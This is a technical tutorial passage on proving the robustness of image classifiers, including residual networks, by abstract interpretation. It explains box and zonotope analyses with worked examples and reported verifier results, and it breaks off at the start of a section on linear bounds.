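# Certifying the classifications of residual networks on input balls by abstract interpretation

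## What is to be proved, and how abstract interpretation proves it

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network assigns the correct class to every input in a specified region, usually a small neighbourhood of one test image. Abstract interpretation proves this by representing the whole region as a geometric shape and passing it through the network. At each layer, it computes a new shape that contains every value the layer can produce from the previous one. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the final shape, the network classifies every input in the region correctly. The method dates from 1977 and was developed to analyse computer programs. Since 2018, researchers have applied it to neural networks, including residual networks, the family of deep image classifiers that includes ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

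### The robustness property

A classifier with k classes is a function N that takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns k scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 points with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and k = 10. Papers on the subject usually call each of the 3,072 values a pixel.

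An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs from a correctly classified input by so little that a person would hardly notice. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a car that a network classifies correctly. Raising the intensity of every pixel by 1/255 makes the network classify it as a bird. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, 1/255 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

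A proof needs an exact meaning for "differs so little". The usual choice is the maximum-norm ball of radius ε around x,

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i },

which holds every input whose pixels each lie within ε of the original. (Geometrically this "ball" is a cube.) Let c be the correct class. The margin against a rival class j is the difference between the two scores,

mⱼ(x′) = N(x′)_c − N(x′)ⱼ,

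and the classification is robust on the ball if mⱼ(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every j ≠ c. In other words, every margin is positive on the ball. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, write the same condition as an inequality between scores and call such a network ε-robust around x.

The property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a car implies nothing about another photograph or a rotated copy of the same one. Properties that hold for all inputs would be stronger, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that they are hard even to formulate for images, because a single pixel has no clear meaning. Robustness is also worth little by itself, because a network that returns the same class for every input is perfectly robust. Evaluations therefore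 report certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the analysis proves robust on the stated ball.

An input ball contains too many images to test one by one. At ε = 1/255, a small radius, each pixel value of an 8-bit image can go down one step, stay the same, or go up one step. Müller and colleagues therefore count 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, in the ball around a single CIFAR-10 photograph. Testing a billion of them would leave almost all of the ball unchecked.

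### What the network computes

The networks considered here can be built from three kinds of operation. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are fixed. Fully connected layers have this form, and so do convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image. For example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image corresponds to a matrix with nine rows and sixteen columns, in which every row holds the same four weights in shifted positions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each number, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

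A residual block applies a few such layers, together called F, to its input x and adds x to the result, so it computes x + F(x). The path that carries x around F to the addition is the skip connection. Deep networks use skip connections because each block has to learn only a correction to its input, and because the training signal can reach early layers through the additions, which makes networks of many dozens of layers trainable.

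The proof is difficult only because of the ReLUs. Without them, the layers would form a single affine map, every margin would have the form a·x′ + b, and its minimum over the ball would be a·x + b − ε·Σ|aᵢ|, which is quick to compute. A ReLU whose input stays positive or stays negative on the whole ball adds no difficulty, since it acts there as the identity or as the constant zero. An unstable ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive on the ball, is not affine there. A network with u unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^u affine pieces on one ball, and a large network can have many thousands of unstable ReLUs.

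### Abstract interpretation in program analysis

Programmers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common, because a program has far too many inputs to run it on all of them. Suppose a program multiplies two variables and later takes the square root of the product. An analyser can ignore the actual values and record only their signs. If both variables are negative, the product is positive, and the square root is safe in every run of the program. If the program adds a negative and a positive number, the analyser has to record "any sign" because either is possible, which loses information but is still correct.

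In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory, worked it out on a simple flowchart language, and presented it as a common account of program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Much of the theory deals with loops, which can run any number of times, so the analyser has to find a description that stays valid however often a loop repeats. This problem mostly doesn't arise for neural networks, because an ordinary classifier applies each layer once and stops. But networks have an enormous number of nonlinear steps. Singh and colleagues say that the classical shapes of program analysis therefore suit networks badly, and researchers have designed new ones.

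The theory needs three ingredients, which Mirman and colleagues define for networks as follows.

- An abstract domain D is a family of shapes. Each member d, an abstract element, is a finite description, such as a list of lower and upper bounds.
- The concretization γ maps a description to the set of actual values for which it stands. If d is the pair of bounds "between 0 and 2", then γ(d) is the set of all real numbers from 0 to 2.
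- An abstract transformer T# is a rule that turns the description before a layer into a description after it.

Write T(S) for the set that results from applying the layer to every point of a set S. The transformer is sound if, for every abstract element d,

T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d)).

The left side is the set of the layer's true results on every point of the shape. The shape usually contains infinitely many points, so we cannot compute this set point by point. The right side is the set that the new description represents, which takes only a finite calculation. The condition requires the right side to contain every possible result, but it allows extra points, so even a rule that always returned "any value at all" would be sound, though useless. The fewer extra points a rule lets in, the more precise it is.

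### Why sound layers give a sound network

Soundness carries over from single layers to whole networks, and the proof takes two steps. Let T₁ and T₂ be consecutive layers with sound transformers T₁# and T₂#. Then for every d,

T₂(T₁(γ(d))) ⊆ T₂(γ(T₁#(d))) ⊆ γ(T₂#(T₁#(d))).

The left inclusion holds because T₁(γ(d)) lies inside γ(T₁#(d)), and enlarging a layer's input set never removes any results. The right inclusion holds because T₂# is sound at T₁#(d). So applying T₁# and then T₂# is sound for the two layers together. Repeating the argument extends this one layer at a time to the whole network.

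A residual block must keep its input x until F(x) has been computed, so the network is not a plain chain. The argument still applies if the "value" passed along is the vector of all numbers that some later operation still needs. The block then first maps x to the pair (x, F(x)) and next maps the pair to its sum, and both steps are ordinary links in a chain. Soundness across a skip connection therefore requires almost no extra work, but a careless rule can lose precision there by ignoring that x and F(x) depend on the same input.

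Because of this result, anyone building an analyser needs to prove only one inclusion for each kind of layer, whatever the network's depth or weights. These inclusions assume exact real arithmetic, however, so a program that computes the bounds with rounded numbers needs further precautions to keep the guarantee.

A certificate now takes the following form. The analyst starts from an element d₀ whose concretization contains the ball, applies the transformers layer by layer, and obtains an output element d_out. If ψ is the set of score vectors in which the correct class comes first, robustness follows from

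N(B(x, ε)) ⊆ γ(d_out) ⊆ ψ.

Composition guarantees the left inclusion. The computer has to check the right one, which amounts to showing that the minimum of each margin over γ(d_out) is positive. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues still state the task in this form in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### AI2

AI2 (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) was the first system to apply this scheme to convolutional networks. To keep the design general, it rewrites every layer as a combination of affine maps and case distinctions. A ReLU on one neuron, for example, becomes "if the value is at least zero, keep it; if it is negative, set it to zero". A domain then only has to support applying an affine map to a shape, cutting a shape with a linear inequality, and joining two shapes into one that contains both. To pass a shape through a ReLU, AI2 cuts it where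 the neuron's value is zero, sets that value to zero throughout the negative part, and joins the two parts. Both the cut and the join can add extra points.

The analysis can use any domain with these operations. The experiments compared boxes, zonotopes and sets of up to 64 zonotopes. A box keeps a separate range for each neuron, and a zonotope also records how neurons vary together. Analysis with general polyhedra, the most precise of the available shapes, took several days even on the smallest networks.

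The tests used ten images from CIFAR-10 and ten from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of the input regions modelled brightening, in which each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could rise independently as far as 1 while all other pixels stayed fixed. These regions were not maximum-norm balls. Six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per network. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved none once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes still proved 80 per cent at that value. The largest convolutional network had 53,000 neurons, and the analysis of a property on the CIFAR-10 network finished within an hour.

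Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex, the leading exact verifier of the time, on the fully connected MNIST networks with a limit of one hour per property. On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of the 60 properties using sets of 64 zonotopes, and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, but Reluplex refuted some of the properties and returned counterexamples, which AI2 could not do.

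These results showed that a sound analysis could handle networks far beyond the reach of exact tools, but the properties were fairly mild. In one example, an image of the digit 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change, whereas a maximum-norm ball lets every pixel change. AI2 also had no rule for skip connections. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Gehr and colleagues measured, for 20 images, how far they could prove robustness along the line on which a standard attack moves the image. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one whose training had included strong attacks. How much an analysis can prove about a network evidently depends on how the network was trained, and this led to certified training, which includes the computed bounds in the training loss.

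### Proved, or unknown

If the output shape lies inside ψ, the analysis returns "proved". If part of the shape lies outside ψ, it returns "unknown", which does not mean "not robust".

A small example from Gehr and colleagues shows why. Take four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and an affine layer whose first output is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂. The property to prove is y₁ ≥ −2, which holds because the four values of y₁ are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the points has x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3, so box analysis bounds y₁ between −3 and 3 and cannot prove the property. The value −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but is not one of the inputs. With a zonotope around the same four points, the range of y₁ is −2 to 2, which proves the property.

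"Unknown" can therefore mean that the ball contains a real adversarial example, or only that the output shape includes points that no input in the ball produces. The output shape alone does not distinguish these cases.

Attacks, by contrast, can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example, typically by following the gradient of the scores. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the wrong class by running the network on it. If it finds none, the ball may be safe or the search may have been too weak. An attack and a sound analysis therefore complement each other, but the input remains undecided when both fail.

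Given enough time, a complete method decides every property, by proof or by counterexample. Completeness is separate from soundness, which means never declaring a false property proved. Reluplex has both. Under the rules of the annual competition for verification tools, given in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns 0, and a wrong result loses 150, as many points as fifteen correct results earn.

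### Why exact answers are expensive

We accept "unknown" as an answer because exact verification is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues' monograph credits this result for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues, who introduced Reluplex in 2017. A more recent construction in Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) clearly shows where the hardness comes from.

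The starting point is 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Given m clauses, each joining three items with "or", the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Each item is a true-or-false variable or its negation. Soltanalian turns each variable into a network input between 0 and 1 and gives each clause four ReLUs. Three of them add 1/3 to the output for each true item in the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true item after the first. A true clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger output, because rounding each of them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The largest output over the cube of inputs is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

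That cube is a maximum-norm ball of radius 1/2, centred at the point whose coordinates all equal 1/2. If the network's output is the score of a rival class and the correct class has the constant score m/3 − 1/6, the margin stays positive on the ball exactly when no assignment makes all the clauses true. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which is impossible unless P = NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed whether P = NP as an unsolved question on 28 November 2026.

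Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove this hardness in general. Under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network after noise of a small fixed size. Having few inputs does not remove it in general either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that deciding whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive stays hard when the input dimension is the parameter, so the super-polynomial part of the running time probably cannot be confined to a factor that depends on that dimension alone.

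These theorems concern the worst case. Soltanalian states explicitly that they do not make typical trained networks hard, and complete tools do settle many practical instances. But they rule out a method that is sound, complete and fast on every network, and abstract interpretation gives up completeness to keep the other two. The certification of a residual network then runs through these steps:

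1. Fix the network, the input, its correct class and ε, so that the property is exact.
2. Choose a domain, such as boxes, zonotopes or linear bounds, and give each kind of layer a sound rule.
3. Carry the shape across the skip connections without forgetting that both paths start from the same values.
4. Run the analysis at full size, where time and memory become the obstacle.
5. If the result is "unknown", refine the analysis, for instance by splitting the problem into smaller ones, or look for a counterexample.
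6. If too many inputs remain undecided, train a network whose bounds are tighter from the start.
7. Check the certificate and the reported figure, including the effect of rounding errors on the computed bounds.

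## Bounding a network with boxes and zonotopes

A box analysis takes little more computation than running the network. A zonotope analysis often gives tighter bounds because it tracks how neurons vary together, but it takes much more time and memory. Both need some preparation of the input ball, the layers and the margins.

### Preparing the ball, the layers and the margins

The maximum-norm ball around an image usually contains points that are not valid images. If valid pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the ball around an image with a black pixel (value 0) includes points where that pixel is −0.1. Mirman and colleagues therefore clip each pixel's interval to the valid range, so that pixel i lies between max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and min(xᵢ + ε, 1). The clipped region is still a box, and it excludes only points that are not valid images. Clipping halves a black pixel's interval,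 from [−0.1, 0.1] to [0, 0.1], and moves its centre to 0.05. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so clipping halves most of the intervals.

Most classifiers also normalize their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier DeepZ, computes the ball on the raw pixels and then applies the normalization as a layer. The order matters because the standard deviations for CIFAR-10 are about 0.2, so a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, on raw pixels becomes about 0.155 after normalization. Applying the radius 0.031 directly to normalized values proves robustness only on a ball a fifth as wide as intended.

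Normalization is an affine map, so it merges with the first affine layer. If t holds the means and D is the diagonal matrix of the reciprocal standard deviations, then

W·D(x − t) + b = (WD)x + (b − WDt).

Batch normalization, which residual networks typically apply after every convolution, merges in the same way. It rescales and shifts each neuron's value using statistics from training. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the parameters of batch normalization are fixed once training ends, so the operation can become part of the affine layer before it. If batch normalization multiplies a neuron's value by g and adds h, the neuron's weights change from w to gw and its bias from b to gb + h. Merging leaves fewer layers to analyse and doesn't change the bounds, because boxes and zonotopes both handle the scaling of single neurons exactly.

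A lower bound on a margin can be very loose if it is computed by bounding the two scores separately and subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. Suppose the correct class has the score 5h + 1 and a rival has the score 5h, where h is a neuron with values between 0 and 1. The margin is always 1, but separate bounds place the correct class's score between 1 and 6 and the rival's between 0 and 5, so they allow a margin as low as 1 − 5 = −4.

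Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last layer. If h is now the vector of values that enters the last layer, and w_c and wⱼ are the rows of weights for the correct class and the rival, then

mⱼ = (w_c − wⱼ)·h + (b_c − bⱼ).

The analysis replaces the k score rows with k − 1 margin rows (nine for CIFAR-10) and bounds each margin directly. In the small example, the two weights of 5 cancel and the bound is exactly 1. Bounding the margin directly is never worse than bounding the two scores separately, because |w_c − wⱼ| is at most |w_c| + |wⱼ| in every coordinate.

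### Boxes

Gowal and colleagues call the box analysis interval bound propagation (IBP). It describes a box by a centre vector p and a radius vector r, so that neuron i lies between pᵢ − rᵢ and pᵢ + rᵢ. An affine layer changes them to

p′ = Wp + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To see why, take a single output neuron. It reaches its largest value when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. Compared with the centre, input i then adds |wᵢ|rᵢ. The smallest value follows in the same way with the ends exchanged.

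A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it maps an input interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for every increasing activation function. Each affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

The box analysis loses precision only in the affine layers, since a ReLU layer maps a box exactly onto another box. After an affine layer, each output interval is the exact range of its neuron over the input box, but the new box also contains combinations of values that the neurons cannot take together.

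A network small enough to check by hand shows the effect. Call it Example A. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, c = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

Here b and c are neurons, not a bias and a class. The true range of c is [0, 2]. If a and b are both positive, c equals a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, c equals that one, which is also at most 2.

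Boxes give a and b the range [−2, 2] each. After the ReLUs, both ranges are [0, 2], so the bounds on their sum are [0, 4]. The sum could equal 4 only if a and b were both 2, but a = 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes b = 0. Boxes include this unreachable value because they don't represent the dependence of a and b on the same two inputs.

Suppose c is the score of a rival class and the correct class has the fixed score 3.5. The margin, 3.5 − c, is always at least 1.5, so the classification is robust. But the box analysis gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so it returns "unknown".

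This loss can compound with depth. The affine part of Example A maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so each output lies in [−2, 2]. Box analysis doubles the radius at each step and gives [−4, 4]. The ratio of the box's width to the true width doubles with every two steps, reaching 1,024 after twenty. Real networks have ReLUs between the affine layers, but a ReLU whose input stays positive changes nothing. Mirman and colleagues report that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, the error of a naive analysis can grow exponentially, causing numerical overflow before the analysis reaches the output.

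### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron v by an affine formula in variables called noise symbols:

v = p_v + g_v1·η₁ + g_v2·η₂ + … + g_vq·η_q, with every ηⱼ in [−1, 1].

The number p_v is the neuron's centre, and the coefficients g determine how strongly each noise symbol moves the neuron's value away from it. Neurons can share noise symbols, which captures the dependence between them. For example, if two neurons are 3 + η₁ and 5 − η₁, each has an interval of width 2, but their sum is always 8.

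The clipped input ball is a zonotope. Giving each pixel value its own symbol ηᵢ, with xᵢ = pᵢ + rᵢηᵢ, represents the ball exactly. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 symbols.

Write the formulas for a whole layer as p + Gη, where G is the matrix of coefficients. An affine layer then gives

W(p + Gη) + b = (Wp + b) + (WG)η.

The equation holds for every choice of the noise symbols, so the rule is exact and needs no new symbol. Unlike the box rule, it also preserves the dependence between the outputs. The map that made the boxes 1,024 times too wide causes no error at all with zonotopes, because the terms with η₂ cancel when they should. When the analysis needs a neuron's range, for instance to decide whether a ReLU is unstable, it computes

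l = p_v − Σ|g_vj| and u = p_v + Σ|g_vj|.

The same formula gives the minimum of a margin over the final zonotope. The analysis can also subtract two scores symbol by symbol, so with zonotopes the merged last layer gives the same bound as subtracting the two scores' formulas.

### The rule for an unstable ReLU

A ReLU needs an approximation only if it is unstable, meaning that the lower and upper bounds on its input satisfy l < 0 < u. Otherwise, its output is given exactly by the formula of its input if l ≥ 0, or by 0 if u ≤ 0.

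The cutting and joining that Gehr and colleagues used for this case in AI2 is slow and imprecise for zonotopes. DeepZ instead encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines and leaves the formulas of all other neurons unchanged. With x as the ReLU's input and y as its output, the rule is

y = λx + μ + μη, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here η is a noise symbol that appears in no other neuron yet. Since l is negative, μ is positive. As η runs from −1 to 1, the output covers the band from λx to λx + 2μ.

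The formula comes from a short calculation. Fix any slope λ between 0 and 1 and look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx. For negative x it equals −λx, and for positive x it equals (1 − λ)x. The difference is therefore 0 at x = 0 and grows towards both ends of the interval, where it reaches −λl on the left and (1 − λ)u on the right. The band has to contain all these values, so its height must be at least

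max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

A larger slope raises −λl and lowers (1 − λ)u, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal. Solving −λl = (1 − λ)u gives λ = u/(u − l), and the height is then −ul/(u − l), which is 2μ. Slopes below 0 need a height greater than u, and slopes above 1 need a height greater than −l, where u and −l both exceed 2μ.

The area of the band is its height times its width u − l. The width is the same for every slope, so the band with the least height also has the least area, −ul. With l = −2 and u = 2, this band has slope 1/2, height 1 and area 4. A slope of 0 would give the box rule written as a zonotope, a band from 0 to u that has area 8 and no longer depends on x.

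Minimizing the area for each neuron doesn't necessarily give the smallest zonotope for the layer. Singh and colleagues point out that one could minimize the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but this takes too much computation, and the analysis could no longer treat each neuron separately. The DeepZ rule handles a neuron in time proportional to the number of noise symbols in its formula.

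### Example A with zonotopes

In Example A the inputs are x₁ = η₁ and x₂ = η₂, so a = η₁ + η₂ and b = η₁ − η₂. These formulas are exact. Both neurons range over [−2, 2], and both ReLUs are unstable with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. The rule adds the symbols η₃ and η₄:

ReLU(a): ½η₁ + ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₃
ReLU(b): ½η₁ − ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₄

In the sum the terms with η₂ cancel, which leaves

c = 1 + η₁ + ½η₃ + ½η₄.

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2, so c lies in [−1, 3]. The fixed score 3.5 exceeds c by a margin of at least 0.5, which proves the robustness that the boxes could not.

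The zonotope's lower bound on c, however, is −1, which is worse than the 0 that boxes give. Boxes give 0 because a ReLU never returns a negative number. The zonotope includes negative values because the lower line of each band, λx, is below zero for negative x. Neither domain is therefore better on every property. If c were the score of the correct class and the rival had the fixed score −0.5, boxes would prove robustness and zonotopes would not.

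An analyser can run both domains and keep the tighter bound at each end. It can also constrain the zonotope by requiring y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for every unstable ReLU, as conditions on the noise symbols. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses these constrained zonotopes. Both methods give [0, 3] in Example A.

| Method | Range of c | Correct score 3.5, rival score c | Correct score c, rival score −0.5 |
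|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | robust | robust |
| Boxes | [0, 4] | unknown | proved |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | proved | unknown |
| Constrained zonotopes | [0, 3] | proved | proved |

The constraints make bounds slower to compute, since reading one off now means solving a linear program instead of adding absolute values. Debbas and colleagues measured this trade-off on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They bounded how far a network's outputs can differ from those of a copy that stores its numbers with few bits. Over 150 runs, constraints reduced the average width of the bounds from 361.1 to 230.0 and raised the average time from 0.002 to 0.382 seconds. They reduced the average width from 2.3 to 1.4 at the smallest radius, and from 1,108.4 to 705.6 at the largest, which was about nine times the smallest. The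 constraints helped at every radius, but the bounds still grew far faster than the input region.

The slope of the band also affects the bounds. If both ReLUs in Example A use the same slope λ between 0 and 1/2, with the lowest band for that slope, the range of c is [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], which always has width 4. A slope of 1/4 gives [−0.5, 3.5], which just fails to prove that c is below the score 3.5. The least-area slope is a good default without information about the property, but a different slope can be better for a particular margin.

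The height of the band can determine whether a zonotope improves on a box. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a network with the same weights as Example A but with inputs between 0 and 1. With these inputs, a is never negative, so only b needs a new symbol. The true output range is again [0, 2]. Boxes give [0, 3], and a zonotope with the least-area band gives [0, 2.5]. Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as high for b and obtain [0, 3], the same as boxes.

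### Max pooling and smooth activations

A max pooling layer divides its input into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. Residual networks for large photographs usually have one near the input. Boxes are easy to propagate through this layer because each output's lower bound is the largest lower bound in its window, and its upper bound is the largest upper bound.

Max pooling is harder to handle with zonotopes. AI2 splits a window into one case for each value that could be the largest, then cuts and joins as it does for a ReLU. It is simpler to use max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), which computes the maximum of two values with affine steps and one ReLU. A window of four values takes three of these two-value maxima. If one value's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output is that value, with no approximation needed. Average pooling is affine, so the exact rule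 for affine maps covers it.

The smooth, S-shaped activations sigmoid and tanh also fit into a band. DeepZ sets the band's slope λ to the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends l and u. The slope of an S-shaped curve between l and u is never below λ, so f(x) − λx never decreases from l to u. Parallel lines of slope λ through (l, f(l)) and (u, f(u)) therefore enclose the curve. This rule gives the exact range of the output, unlike the ReLU rule, whose lower end is too low. But it adds a new noise symbol for every neuron whose input is not constant, while a stable ReLU adds none.

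### Noise symbols and the cost of the analysis

The number of noise symbols largely determines how much time and memory a zonotope analysis needs. The matrix G has one row for each neuron and one column for each symbol, and every affine layer multiplies all the columns by its weights. With q symbols, this takes about as much work as running the layer on q + 1 images, whereas boxes need the equivalent of two. For a CIFAR-10 image, q is 3,072 at the first layer, and it grows with depth because every unstable ReLU adds another column. A layer with 64 feature maps of size 32 × 32 has 65,536 neurons, so with 10,000 symbols it needs 655 million coefficients, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

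Hybrid zonotopes let the user choose a point between boxes and zonotopes. Goubault and Putot introduced them in 2008 for program analysis, and Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, brought them to the training of neural networks. A hybrid zonotope describes a neuron v by a centre C_v, a private error B_v ≥ 0 and shared error coefficients E_v1 to E_vq:

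v = C_v + B_v·β_v + Σ E_vj·ηⱼ, with β_v and every ηⱼ in [−1, 1].

The symbol β_v appears only in neuron v, while the symbols ηⱼ can be shared by many neurons. The range of neuron v is C_v ± (B_v + Σⱼ|E_vj|). The abstraction is a box if there are no shared symbols, and an ordinary zonotope if every private error B_v is zero.

An affine layer maps the shared coefficients E to WE, as in a zonotope, and the private errors B to |W|B, as in a box. This is sound but loses some dependence. If a neuron with a private error feeds two neurons in the next layer, each receives an independent copy of the error, and the copies can no longer cancel.

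In return, the analysis needs no new column for an unstable ReLU, because it can add the band's error μ to the neuron's private error. In Example A, each ReLU receives a private error of ½, so the sum c = 1 + η₁ has a private error of 1. The range is still [−1, 3], but the analysis uses two shared symbols instead of four. The range would differ only if later layers combined ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) in several ways and then subtracted the results. Special layers can also turn private errors into shared ones, or shared errors into private ones, at chosen points in a network. Mirman and colleagues used these layers to train residual networks.

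Bird and colleagues (2023) use the name "hybrid zonotope" differently, for a zonotope with additional variables that can take only two values. These hybrid zonotopes represent a ReLU exactly, but computing bounds with them requires integer programming. Debbas and colleagues mention them as a possible extension.

### DeepZ's results

In 2018, Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ, which uses zonotopes with the new ReLU rule, on maximum-norm balls around the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. This was a much harder test than most of the brightening properties in the AI2 experiments. The larger networks, all trained with an early form of certified training, gave the following results.

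| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, "residual" | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

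In the three rows for the same MNIST network, the running time rises from 5 to 17 seconds as the ball grows, because a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. On a small fully connected network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster and much more precise than AI2. On the same network, it proved as many properties as Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and was up to 2.5 times faster.

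The percentages depend heavily on how the network was trained. Training fully connected CIFAR-10 ReLU networks against attacks made them hardly more provable than ordinary training did. But on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with certified training, DeepZ proved 75 per cent of the properties at ε = 0.01, more than on the same network with ordinary training. Even with certified training, the 50 per cent in the last row of the table is for a radius of only about 1.5/255.

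The "residual" network also differs from a ResNet. It sends the image through two separate convolutional branches and concatenates their outputs. It never adds a block's input to that block's output, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how precisely zonotopes handle the sum x + F(x).

### Zonotopes in 2026

Debbas and colleagues still use the DeepZ rule, unchanged, for the original network and derive a similar band for the rounding steps of the low-precision copy. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, a toolbox that pushes zonotopes through a network, to verify language models. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to simultaneously train and verify a network that serves as a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

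Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes to prove a property over a whole input region instead of the ball around one image. They call a network globally robust if, whenever it classifies an input with confidence above a threshold, it gives every input within ε of it the same class. The threshold is necessary because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Proving the property requires comparing the network's runs on two nearby inputs.

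Ordinary zonotopes make the comparison difficult. Suppose we analyse Example A twice on the same input and subtract the two formulas for c. The true difference is 0, but each run introduces its own new symbols for the two unstable ReLUs. These symbols don't cancel, so the subtraction only bounds the difference by [−2, 2].

A differential zonotope avoids this by keeping a third set of formulas for the difference Δ between the two runs. An affine layer changes Δ to WΔ, and the bias drops out. For a ReLU with input x in one run and x − Δ in the other, the analysis bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ) directly. If Δ is 0 before the ReLU, it is 0 afterwards, even if the ReLU is unstable. As in the merged last layer, bounding the difference directly is more precise than bounding the two quantities separately and subtracting the bounds.

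The two inputs also need the right mixture of shared and separate symbols. With a common range of [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, Athavale and colleagues use

x = 0.5 + 0.45η + 0.05η′ and y = 0.5 + 0.45η + 0.05η″.

The shared symbol η moves both inputs together, and η′ and η″ move them apart by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that these formulas cover exactly the pairs in the range that differ by at most ε. If x and y shared all their symbols, they would always be equal, and the analysis would miss every pair of different inputs. With no shared symbols, they could differ by as much as 1.

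Their tool, TwoSafe, splits the input zonotope into smaller ones when a proof fails. It took 1.4 seconds to prove global robustness at ε = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6 for a 500-ReLU network that recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings. At ε = 0.01 it succeeded only with the threshold at 0.99, the highest of the five tested. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and ε = 0.001, it took 182 seconds with the threshold at 0.99 and 6,742 seconds with it at 0.7. The previous verifier for this property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The largest network that DeepZ analysed in 2018 was more than 100 times the size of the 500-ReLU network, but for the simpler property of robustness around a single image.

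## Linear bounds and back-substitution

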